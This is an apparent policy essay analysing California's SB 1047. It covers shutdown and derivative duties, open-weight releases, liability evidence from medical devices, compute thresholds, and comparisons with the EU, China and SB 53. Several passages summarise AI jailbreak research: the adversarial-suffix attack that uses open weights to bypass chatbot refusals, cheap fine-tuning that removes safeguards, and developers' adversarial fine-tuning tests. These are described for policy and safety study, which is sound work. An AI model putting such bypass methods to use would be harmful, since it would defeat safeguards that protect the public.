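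The committee rewrote the definition later that month. Its analysis, *SB 1047*, explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself. Li therefore misdescribed the new text when she wrote in August that covered models had to "include" a kill switch.

SB 1047's July text left some doubt about whether developers had to be able to shut down unmodified copies of a model outside their control. The better reading is that the duty did not cover those copies. The timing supports this reading, since developers had to have the shutdown capability before training began, when nobody else could have had a copy.

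Li's fear that someone would delete downloaded programs has a little more basis in the July text than the shutdown duty alone suggests. A court could order a developer to delete a covered model and any derivatives the developer controlled, but only if the model had caused harm, been involved in theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The developer had no way to delete copies other people had downloaded. The enrolled bill mentions only injunctions in general.

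Only a cloud company could have shut down someone else's downloaded copy of a model, but its shutdown duty applied only to customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. Hardly any academics would have rented that much.

Li was therefore right that developers needed a way to shut down covered models, but probably wrong that this threatened the models people had downloaded. The second claim was understandable on 6 August but would have been much harder to defend by 22 August, when the California Legislature had printed the final definition. That version also replaced "any of the following" with "all of the following", so a developer could no longer argue that being able to stop training was enough. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, stated explicitly that the shutdown requirement did not apply to released copies used by other people.

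### Who answered for modified copies

The June text exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto another machine and claim that the copy was exempt. It closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, so they also had to consider copies held by other people.

The version the California Legislature passed limited several duties to derivatives the developer controlled, but it did not limit the duties that mattered most for an open release.

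| Duty in the final bill | Did it extend to derivatives outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Protect against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Include a procedure for testing the risk from derivatives | Yes |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards against critical harm | Yes |
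| Take reasonable care to make harms traceable to the model | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Refrain from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, the risk from derivatives counted |

Traceability would have been especially difficult for an open developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what customers ask the model to do. Once a developer has published the weights, it has to rely on something like a hidden mark in the model's output, which a user with the weights may be able to remove.

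The paperwork might also have lasted longer for open models. The bill would have required developers to sign a statement of compliance each year while the covered model, or any derivative they controlled, remained in use or available. A company can retire a model that it runs itself, but it cannot withdraw published weights, so it might have had to keep filing statements for an open model it no longer supported. The bill did not make clear whether copies on other people's websites would have been enough to require further statements.

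The Assembly committee doubted that developers could do all that the bill asked. The bill held the original developer responsible for a copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned that copy with 3×10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote in *SB 1047*. It compared the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that can start to change a model's behaviour with the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used in GPT-4's initial training. The GPT-4 figure came from a leak, and the committee thought it was probably in the right range but might not be entirely reliable.

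Three tenths of 13 trillion tokens is 3.9 trillion, nearly 20 million times 200,000. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, so fine-tuning a model with 405 billion parameters on 200,000 tokens would take about 5×10^17 FLOP. One H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed could do that much arithmetic in about 20 minutes for roughly 50 cents, although a model of that size would have to be spread over several chips.

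This is a good reason to doubt that safeguards built into an open model will survive, but a weaker reason to think that a developer could not have complied. If an attacker can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, the developer can do the same before release and test what the model can then do. A small amount of fine-tuning is also more likely to uncover knowledge the model already has than to teach it much biology.

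The harder case is a specialist team that spends $9 million fine-tuning a covered model on private laboratory data the developer has never seen. At $1.44 per chip-hour, that would buy about 9×10^24 FLOP. The team might produce something dangerous that the developer had no practical way to anticipate. Because the fine-tuning would have fallen below the bill's threshold, the developer would still have had to take reasonable care over the risk.

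Wiener's $10 million floor made this division of responsibility harder to change. Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the computing threshold so that responsibility passed much sooner to the person doing the fine-tuning, which would have relieved open developers and burdened researchers and startups. The floor prevented this for anyone spending up to $10 million, so the companies that supplied open models remained responsible for cheap modifications. Both sides discussed the floor as a concession to open development, but it did more for people who build on other people's models than for companies deciding whether to publish their own.

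All this assumes that a court would have corrected the drafting error in the enrolled bill's definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definition excluded copies that someone had fine-tuned cheaply, which would have made the problem much smaller.

Other August changes helped developers of open models. The July text banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause" a critical harm, and the final text changed "can cause" to "will cause." The new wording emphasizes how likely a disaster is rather than whether one is possible. The legislature also excluded harms that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether an attacker could have done the same harm anyway.

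That last question would have mattered more as open models multiplied. If two companies published similar models and a criminal used the second, the second company could not have relied on the bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information by showing that the first company's model gave the same answers, because information from another covered model did not count. It could have argued that its own release made no difference. A court might have accepted this, but few companies would want to test the argument in court.

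### Were any open models large enough?

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model, on 23 July 2024, two weeks before Li's op-ed appeared. According to Meta's technical report, training used 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That was 38 percent of the bill's computing threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model, regardless of its cost.

Wiener said he was aiming at models that "as far as we know, do not exist today" but soon would (Lacourt, 2024, *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*). The students Li was worried about could have kept using Llama 3.1 405B and every smaller model in its family.

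Its successors might have reached the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken about 2.6 times as much training compute. If Meta had doubled its compute every five months, as was typical for notable models, it would have got there in about seven months. Li's prediction is best read as being about models that companies might have published from 2025 onwards, although she wrote as if the damage would begin when the bill passed.

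### Would companies have kept their weights private?

A company that kept its weights private would still have needed a safety protocol, tests, yearly audits and a signed statement, even for a model that only its own staff used. The extra burden of an open release might have influenced its decision about whether to publish the weights. That burden came mainly from responsibility for other people's modifications, though the company would have had no shutdown or incident-reporting duties for copies it did not control.

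Even a small extra cost could matter. Suppose publishing the weights would be worth $5 million more to a company than keeping them private, and losing a lawsuit after a disaster would cost it $500 million. An additional 1 percent chance of losing such a lawsuit would cancel the benefit. A company might put the chance far lower if it was confident that courts would recognise its care, but might not if it expected a jury to look for someone to blame.

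Some companies had strong reasons to publish their models anyway. On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open releases helped Meta avoid depending on competitors' systems, and that selling access to models was not its business. A company that depends on such sales gives up much more by publishing its weights, so even a small legal risk could be enough to deter it.

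The best direct evidence of what Meta intended is its lobbying. Lacourt quoted Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, as telling lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Meta knew its plans better than any professor, but it had an interest in making the bill sound harmful. A general warning like this is much weaker evidence than a decision to cancel a particular release.

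Meta made such a decision in July 2024, when it said that it would not offer its forthcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the multimodal versions from individuals and companies based in the EU. European researchers lost lawful access to an open model because a company disliked the regulation where they worked, which is roughly what Li expected to happen in California.

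The comparison with Europe is limited. Meta's dispute there was largely about using personal data for training, and it could avoid much of the problem by excluding one region. A licence that excluded Californians would not have removed Meta's duties under SB 1047, because those duties fell on the developer wherever its users lived. Meta would have had to choose between complying and publishing nowhere. Withdrawing a model everywhere would have hurt Meta more than excluding one region, and would also have done more harm to everyone else.

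According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks upstream without unduly burdening open development. A practical reason to put the duty on the original developer is that it is often the only party with the staff and computing power to test a very large model thoroughly.

### What researchers would have lost

A researcher who uses a closed model through its developer's website can send it questions and read the answers. With the weights, she can also examine the calculations inside the model, change them and see what happens. She can repeat an experiment years later, even if the company has altered or retired the model. The Assembly committee noted in its analysis that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed tools.

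The AI Alliance made a similar argument about safety, writing that access to weights helps people find vulnerabilities and improves security in both open and closed models. It cited support from 25 AI experts and a joint statement on openness with more than 1,200 signatories. These numbers show support among people who chose to sign, but they don't measure how much research depends on open weights.

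*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a well-known safety paper, illustrates the argument. Zou, Wang and colleagues looked for strings of text that would make a chatbot answer requests it was supposed to refuse. Their method needed the weights because it used the model's internal calculations to decide which characters to change. They found such strings using open models, then showed that the same strings often worked on closed commercial chatbots, whose weights they did not have.

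The open models they used included Vicuna, which a team including the Berkeley professors Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica had made by fine-tuning Meta's original LLaMA. Both men, who later asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, therefore had first-hand experience of what open weights make possible. But the larger version of Vicuna had only 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained the underlying model on about a trillion tokens, which takes roughly 8×10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the bill's threshold. The research needed open weights, but SB 1047 would not have applied to the ones it used.

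The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues suggests that this was typical. Fine-tuning and running existing models, two of the common tasks in the survey, both require weights that someone else has trained, so academics needed a supply of open models. But the typical respondent had four GPUs, which limited the models they could use. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, while four 80-gigabyte A100s hold 320. A researcher could fit the weights by compressing them to about a quarter of their size, with some loss of accuracy and little room for anything else.

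Most academics would have needed a shared cluster or rented machines to study a covered model. If a developer trained a conventional model on 20 tokens for each parameter, a common rule of thumb, the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would produce one with about 900 billion parameters. Developers often use more data and fewer parameters than that, but a covered model small enough for an ordinary laboratory would have been unusual.

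Some research needs the largest models. Findings about a small model may not hold for a much larger one, and a small model cannot show whether an advanced system can help design a pathogen. Researchers who study dangerous abilities, or how abilities change with scale, would have lost the most if developers had withheld covered models. These researchers were a minority, though probably an important one for AI safety.

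Researchers would have had several substitutes for a large model that a company kept private. The company could still have published smaller models, as Meta had always done alongside its biggest releases. A small model trained from scratch would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, because the bill defined derivatives as copies. This would have been true even if the company had trained it on text generated by its largest model, although using a covered model this way would probably have triggered the bill's duties for that model.

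Companies could also have given selected researchers access to a model's weights under contract, though the bill did not require them to. Such contracts would have worked best for established professors at rich universities and worst for the students Li had in mind.

The advisory committee on open-source AI, which Wiener's August amendments removed, might have increased the supply of smaller models. It would have advised the legislature on tax credits and other incentives for developing open models below the threshold. Neither side seems to have discussed the lost incentives much. For an ordinary university laboratory, more good models with 10 or 70 billion parameters might have been more useful than one larger model it could barely run.

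### Open releases after the veto

Open-weight models continued to improve after Newsom's veto, and many of the most important ones came from outside the United States. The table gives estimates of their training compute, based on the developers' own figures and assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimates count only those active parameters.

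| Model and developer | Weights released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta (United States) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek (China) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 3% |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI (China) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 3% |
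| Apertus 70B, Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | 6% |

SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 or Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were among the strongest open models of their time, yet each used less than a tenth as much computing as Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers could get very capable open models well below the bill's computing threshold, which undermines the claim that they depended on covered ones. It also suggests that a model could become dangerous without being covered, which should worry the bill's supporters.

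The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, and they published its training data and methods as well as its weights. It's an example of the public investment that Li wanted, and it would have been far below the bill's threshold.

Foreign releases would also have partly replaced any open models that American developers withheld. California might have found it very hard to enforce a judgment against a Chinese developer with no staff or property in the state, and a student could still have downloaded that developer's weights. Researchers would therefore have been less likely to run out of open models, but SB 1047 might have shifted some of the supply to companies that California could not hold to its safety standards.

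Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. Neither estimate measures how far behind open models would have been under SB 1047, but both cover a period when no such law was in force and their supply was healthy.

Meta became more cautious about open releases even though SB 1047 never became law. When it released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, it previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, without publishing its weights. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the Llama 4 data, training took about 5×10^25 FLOP, around half the bill's threshold. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about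 what it chose to open source.

Newsom vetoed the bill, so Meta had other reasons to hold back, which might have included disappointing results, competition, cost and safety. If he had signed it, opponents could easily have blamed the bill for Meta's decision. A rise in open releases after the veto is equally hard to interpret, because Chinese companies might have published just as much under SB 1047, and an American company might have published more or less. Measuring the bill's effect would require comparing companies that faced the law with similar companies that did not, and the veto made that comparison impossible.

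A later release offers a test of the narrower claim that no developer could assess what strangers might do with its weights. In August 2025, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They concluded that even the modified version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

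The final bill would have required much the same procedure if the model had been large enough. OpenAI's experiment shows that a well-funded company can run a serious test of this kind and still decide to publish. The test may still have missed things an attacker could do, and a court might not have accepted it as reasonable care.

### How much the withheld models would have been worth

Aaronson and the academics who wrote to Newsom in September accepted that liability would stop the release of some open models, so part of the dispute was about whether losing them would do any harm.

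The report that Lofgren cited to Wiener came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked to study powerful models with widely available weights. The agency published it on 30 July 2024, a week before Li's op-ed. It compared the added risk from open weights with the risk that already existed from closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out later, so it recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

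Opponents could fairly cite the report against a general restriction on open models, but SB 1047 barred a release only when a covered model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone who agreed with the agency could still have supported a duty to test the largest models, because testing is one way to get the evidence the agency wanted. The agency's uncertainty does, however, support the University of California researchers' complaint that the science of measuring these risks was immature. A developer cannot easily tell safe releases from dangerous ones if the government's experts are unsure how to do it.

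If tests show that a model would help an amateur start an epidemic, keeping its weights private hinders some research but protects a great many people. If the model is harmless and the company withholds it only because its lawyers are nervous, researchers lose access and nobody benefits. SB 1047 would probably have led developers to withhold some models of each kind. The bill's supporters mostly described the first case and its opponents the second, and neither group estimated how often either would occur.

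## Would safety duties and liability have slowed innovation?

Economists have found that liability sometimes makes companies cautious and sometimes makes them spend more on research. Li predicted only caution, writing that developers would "pull back and act defensively". Bengio expected the bill to advance "long-term innovation" and encourage research on AI safety. Neither mentioned the evidence from other industries. Most of it concerns product liability, the law that lets people injured by a defective product sue the companies that made or supplied it.

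### What liability did to research in other industries

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s. Viscusi and Moore measured each company's exposure by the cost of its product liability insurance and related that exposure to research intensity, usually defined as research spending as a share of sales. At the sample average, liability costs raised research intensity by 15 percent, so a company that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research would have spent $115 million. The effect was positive when expected liability costs were low or moderate, and negative when they were very high.

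This supports the academics who backed the bill, but comparing companies at a single point in time can mislead about cause and effect. Insurers may charge inventive companies more because nobody knows the risks of new products, in which case the research would be causing the higher premiums, not resulting from them.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) offers a cleaner test by studying American states that limited the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. Patenting of medical devices fell in those states, though it should have risen if fear of lawsuits held back invention. A 2016 draft by Galasso and Luo, using patent data from 1985 to 2005, put the fall at about 14 percent. The fall came mostly after five years, and it was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring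 instruments did not change, which makes it less likely that those states had simply become less inventive.

Doctors seem to have bought new devices partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they bought fewer once lawsuits became less costly. Li feared this kind of defensive behaviour, but here it funded new technology. The limits on damages had no significant effect on the most or least valuable patents, so the most valuable inventions may have depended little on liability.

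The doctors were customers, though, and SB 1047 would have put the duties on the maker. An AI developer would have been a customer too when it bought security tools or paid outsiders to test its model, and the academics who wrote to Newsom in September had this in mind when they predicted that liability would encourage safety research. When deciding whether to release a model, the developer would have been more like a device maker worried about being sued.

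The evidence for medical device makers is direct. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched large groups of lawsuits with applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new products. While a company was defending such lawsuits, which took seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new device in the same product category. Competitors in that category also became more cautious, though less so.

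Li was therefore right that companies facing lawsuits hold products back. But applications fell only in the affected category, and they recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The companies' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

This might reassure an AI company less than a device maker. A device maker with dozens of product lines can keep introducing pacemakers while it defends lawsuits over hip replacements. But an AI company that sells access to one general-purpose model has most of its business in a single category, so even a "localised" slowdown could affect nearly everything it does.

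Galasso and Luo also described their earlier research on CT scanners, which use X-rays to make detailed images of the body. After widespread news coverage of scanner accidents, the whole industry innovated more, especially in features that reduced radiation risk. Publicity about an AI accident might have a similar effect, with or without SB 1047.

### When the supplier is the one who gets sued

Li could have found her best evidence in the market for medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, bought a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had plenty of money.

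Patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 people. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each artificial joint had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. In January 1993, DuPont told its customers that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with them. Other large suppliers also left the market.

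Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured how research on other kinds of implant changed afterwards. They compared American implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw joints and breast implants because those products were themselves the subject of lawsuits. In a 2019 draft, they reported that implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of supply, and not just lower demand from worried patients, contributed to the decline.

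Their model shows why a supplier might leave a market altogether instead of charging more:

1. The supplier sells a material at price *p*, and a share 1 − *p* of possible customers buy it.
2. Each unit sold exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost *l*, so its profit is (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*).
3. The most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2, at which a share (1 − *l*)/2 of customers buy.
4. With no liability, half of the customers buy. If *l* is 0.5, only a quarter do. Once *l* reaches 1, nobody buys at a price that would cover the supplier's costs, so it leaves.

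A supplier can stop selling to one industry and still do well if most of its sales are to others. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in polymer patenting, even at DuPont. The implant makers bore the loss, and their counterparts here are the startups and universities Li wanted to protect.

A developer that sells access to an AI model can raise the price to recover some of its expected liability, but one that gives away the weights has to absorb the whole cost or keep them private. The economic model therefore fits open releases particularly well.

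Galasso and Luo thought that the same thing could happen elsewhere if harms were hard to predict and the supplier's customers were small companies that might go bankrupt when sued. They named AI and robotics as fields where this could be a concern. But several differences make an AI developer less likely to behave as DuPont did:

- DuPont sold a standard material, told customers that it was not made for medical use, and left the design of the implants to them. An AI developer designs its model, trains it to refuse some requests and can test it for dangerous abilities.
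- Implants brought DuPont almost no revenue, so leaving was cheap. A company that sells access to its most advanced model would be giving up its main business. This is less true of an open release.
- DuPont faced hundreds of private lawsuits. The Attorney General alone would have enforced SB 1047, and only over the duties in the bill.
- An implant maker needed more polymer for each new device. Researchers who have already downloaded a model can keep copying it even if the developer never publishes another.

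DuPont owed the plaintiffs nothing in the cases that went to trial, but it still decided that the implant business was not worth the cost of proving this. Its experience also weakens a reply that Bengio and Lessig could make to Li, that a careful developer would owe nothing under a reasonable-care standard. A company may leave a market because it expects to be sued often, even if it expects to win.

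Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo presented this as an illustration rather than a measurement of the law's effect. An exemption on the same terms would not have helped developers of covered models much, because they design the models that might cause the harm.

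Fewer patents are not necessarily a loss to society, since some of the missing implants might have injured people. In an appendix, Galasso and Luo estimated that society lost at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits from the missing devices, or $11.9 billion assuming hospitals would have adopted them at typical rates. They did not subtract the benefit of having fewer dangerous devices.

### How much liability the bill would have added

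The bill's effects would have depended on how much liability it added to what developers already faced. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said that AI developers already had a duty of reasonable care under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If so, victims of a disaster could have sued a careless developer without the bill, and Li's fear of liability would also have applied to existing law.

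But if the bill added little liability, as its supporters argued, it would have given developers little new reason to do the safety research the supporters predicted. Adding more liability would have made both that prediction and Li's more plausible.

SB 1047's main addition was a public official who could sue for breaches of specific duties, sometimes before anyone was hurt. The bill would also have made developers publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which would have given victims more evidence to use and might have encouraged private lawsuits. The FDA normally published reports of injuries linked to medical devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept a separate, undisclosed collection for about 100 product categories. Galasso and Luo used this difference to show that public information substantially affected the likelihood of litigation.

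Some evidence supports Neil Chilson's worry that developers would stick to common practice. Galasso and Luo cited a 1999 experiment in which judges preferred older products with known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If judges treated AI safeguards the same way, developers would have had reason to hesitate before using a better but unfamiliar method. The bill's emphasis on rigorous investigation might have reduced this bias without removing it.

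### Aircraft and medicines

Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments and companies had worked together to make aircraft, medicines and other complex technologies "remarkably safe and reliable". They were answering people who thought AI companies could be trusted to regulate themselves. The examples show that a heavily regulated industry can produce safe products that people want, but not how many products the rules kept companies from developing.

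The examples also involve stricter rules than SB 1047's. An American drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new medicine, but the professors praised the bill for not requiring such permission. They also blamed Boeing's safety failures on regulators who had let the company regulate itself, which is an awkward example for supporters of a bill that required outside audits but had no approving agency.

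Medical devices give a better idea of how approval requirements affect innovation, because the FDA has moved some types from stricter to lighter rules. A 2023 study by Parker Rogers compared those types with similar ones over four decades. He summarised it in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation.

When the FDA moved devices such as spinal implants from strict to moderate testing requirements, patent filings and applications for new products rose by 200 percent relative to the comparison groups. Some kinds of injury and malfunction also became more common. When the agency moved lower-risk devices such as hospital beds from moderate requirements to none, companies became more exposed to lawsuits. Patent filings rose by 50 percent, and harmful incidents became less common.

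Rogers's results weaken the professors' analogy with medicines but support their case for SB 1047. The results suggest that approval rules can hold back much innovation, and that the threat of lawsuits can improve safety while holding back less. The bill would have relied on lawsuits rather than approval, but also required developers to test their models, so it combined elements of both approaches.

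The improvements in safety were greatest at larger companies, probably because a small company can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. Most developers of covered models would have been large. Hospital beds, however, fail often enough for companies to learn from lawsuits and improve the next version. The bill was meant to prevent a first disaster, and developers would learn from lawsuits slowly and only after terrible harm.

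### What companies had promised, and what Europe and China required

The professors also claimed that large developers had already promised many of the bill's measures, and that Europe and China had stricter rules. The promises included those that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In Europe, the AI Act's special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" began to apply in August 2025. The table compares these promises and duties with the final bill.

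| SB 1047 | Seoul commitments | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety protocol, published with redactions | Published safety framework | Documentation for regulators; a voluntary Code of Practice adds a safety framework |
| Tests for critical harms | Tests against risk thresholds that each company chooses | Evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
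| No release at unreasonable risk | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No automatic ban, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Protection against theft of weights | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Full shutdown | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Independent audit every year | No; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | No yearly audit in the Act |
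| Incident reports within 72 hours | No deadline | Reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Penalties tied to the cost of training, plus damages | None | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The professors' claim is accurate, because the Seoul commitments overlap with the bill on the most important safety work. The commitments went further than the bill in one respect, since companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, while the bill would have let them train such a model and keep testing it.

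But companies chose their own thresholds in Seoul and could change them later, whereas a court applying SB 1047 could have ruled that a company's standards were too low. The overlap is therefore better evidence about the cost of testing than about the cost of liability.

The comparison with Europe is sound on scope. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes Article 51 of the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill's threshold was ten times higher and applied only if the developer had also spent $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European threshold but would have fallen below California's. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the European Commission can also decide to place a model under the special duties.

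Europe's maximum fines for large companies are higher than those in SB 1047. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million, although damages after a disaster could have added much more.

Still, SB 1047 was not "less restrictive" in every respect, since its yearly audit and full shutdown requirements had no direct equivalent in the Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also points out that the bill placed obligations on companies providing computing power and on auditors, as well as on developers.

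*SB 1047*, an essay in the Accountable AI newsletter, makes the professors' case about China in more detail. According to the essay, Chinese regulators already required developers of large language models to pass extensive testing before deployment. That is stricter than the bill, which left the decision to deploy to the developer. But the Chinese government was largely concerned with controlling the content that models produce for the public, so its rules are weak evidence about the cost of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

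Stricter rules can still keep new technology from people, as Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models from Europe shows. In China, rules on testing before release evidently did not stop DeepSeek and Moonshot AI from releasing their open-weight models, though nobody knows what the companies would have done without that testing.

### What compliance might have cost

Mark Lemley, a professor of law and technology at Stanford, expected compliance with SB 1047 to be a "significant burden" but gave no figure. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said that companies like Google could set up monitoring and compliance systems but that startups would find this much harder. He also described the bill as requiring companies to evaluate "all AI projects" and worried about a model designed to write poetry. Such a model would have been covered only if it had passed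 both of the bill's thresholds.

Estimates for the EU's AI Act give a rough idea of what compliance might cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. These figures cannot both apply to a model covered by SB 1047, because €400,000 is less than half of 1 percent of a $100 million training cost, while 17 percent is $17 million. The percentage probably comes from much smaller systems, for which a few hundred thousand euros is a large share of the budget.

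AEI, a think tank that often opposes new regulation, called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead asked chatbots to act as compliance officers for California's privacy rules on risk assessment. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. At $200 an hour, 580 hours would cost $116,000. The chatbots' figures are guesses, and a privacy assessment is much simpler than finding out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, but the gap does suggest that official estimates can be far too low.

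The cost of complying with SB 1047 would have depended mainly on how much safety work a developer was already doing. Suppose a company had to hire ten more specialists at $400,000 each and pay $1 million for its yearly audit. The total, $5 million, would equal 5 percent of the computing cost of a $100 million model, but only 1 percent for a $500 million model. The largest companies would therefore have had some advantage over the smallest covered ones. Even so, an extra $5 million would probably not have stopped a company from developing the $100 million model.

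Delay might have cost companies more than salaries would have. The bill set no waiting period, but a developer that needed two extra months of testing could have lost customers to a competitor. Companies keeping their Seoul promises would already have been spending some of that time on testing.

### Public confidence

The professors also expected the bill to help AI companies by raising public confidence. Li too wanted policy to "build consumer confidence", so they disagreed about whether SB 1047 would do it. The professors' claim depends on rules making people more confident and on more confident people using AI more.

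Galasso and Luo cited research by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town on coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. The research found that stricter testing requirements encouraged doctors to adopt new stents by reducing their worries about quality. A hospital deciding whether to build an AI model into its equipment might respond the same way to a published audit.

Rogers's study suggests the opposite. After the FDA moved medical devices from strict to moderate requirements, ten times as many new companies entered the market. Supporters of medical regulation had argued that approval helps little-known companies because customers trust what the FDA has tested, but any trust these companies lost mattered less than the costs they saved.

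Pew Research Center surveys support the professors' statement that the public was losing confidence in AI. In August 2023, 52 percent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 38 percent in December 2022. But people were evidently willing to use a technology that worried them, since the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in mid-2023 to 34 percent in early 2025, while about half remained more concerned than excited.

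AI use might have grown even faster if people had been less worried. Confidence may also matter more to companies making expensive, long-term decisions than to someone trying a free chatbot. But SB 1047 would not have addressed many everyday worries. A person who avoids AI because it makes things up or might take her job would have learned little about either problem from an audit about biological weapons.

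### Why SB 53 cannot settle the argument

California later passed SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, which may look like a test of SB 1047. The two use the same computing threshold, and Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that New York's RAISE Act does too. SB 53 took effect at the beginning of 2026, so anyone can now look at what developers have done under it.

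SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. According to Brookings, developers must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Li was worried about liability for misuse, not about transparency. SB 53 does not impose a general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, as SB 1047 would have, and it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that published an honest report, followed its own safety framework and then released a dangerous model would probably not have broken SB 53. It could still be sued for negligence under ordinary tort law, as it could before SB 53.

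Steady innovation since January 2026 is weak evidence against Li, just as a slowdown would be weak evidence for her, because SB 53 does not contain the rule that worried her. We could learn something about the cost of the duties SB 53 shares with SB 1047, such as writing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, if developers disclosed what they spend on them. Those figures would leave out the cost of SB 1047's yearly audits and full shutdown requirement, and whatever a company would have spent to avoid being the first one the Attorney General sued.

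## How lawmakers used the academic arguments

Lawmakers who opposed SB 1047 relied mainly on the academics' arguments that the bill would discourage open models and that nobody could yet measure AI risks well enough to regulate them. They said much less about universities. Nancy Pelosi repeated Li's warning about academia, but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

### Letters from Congress

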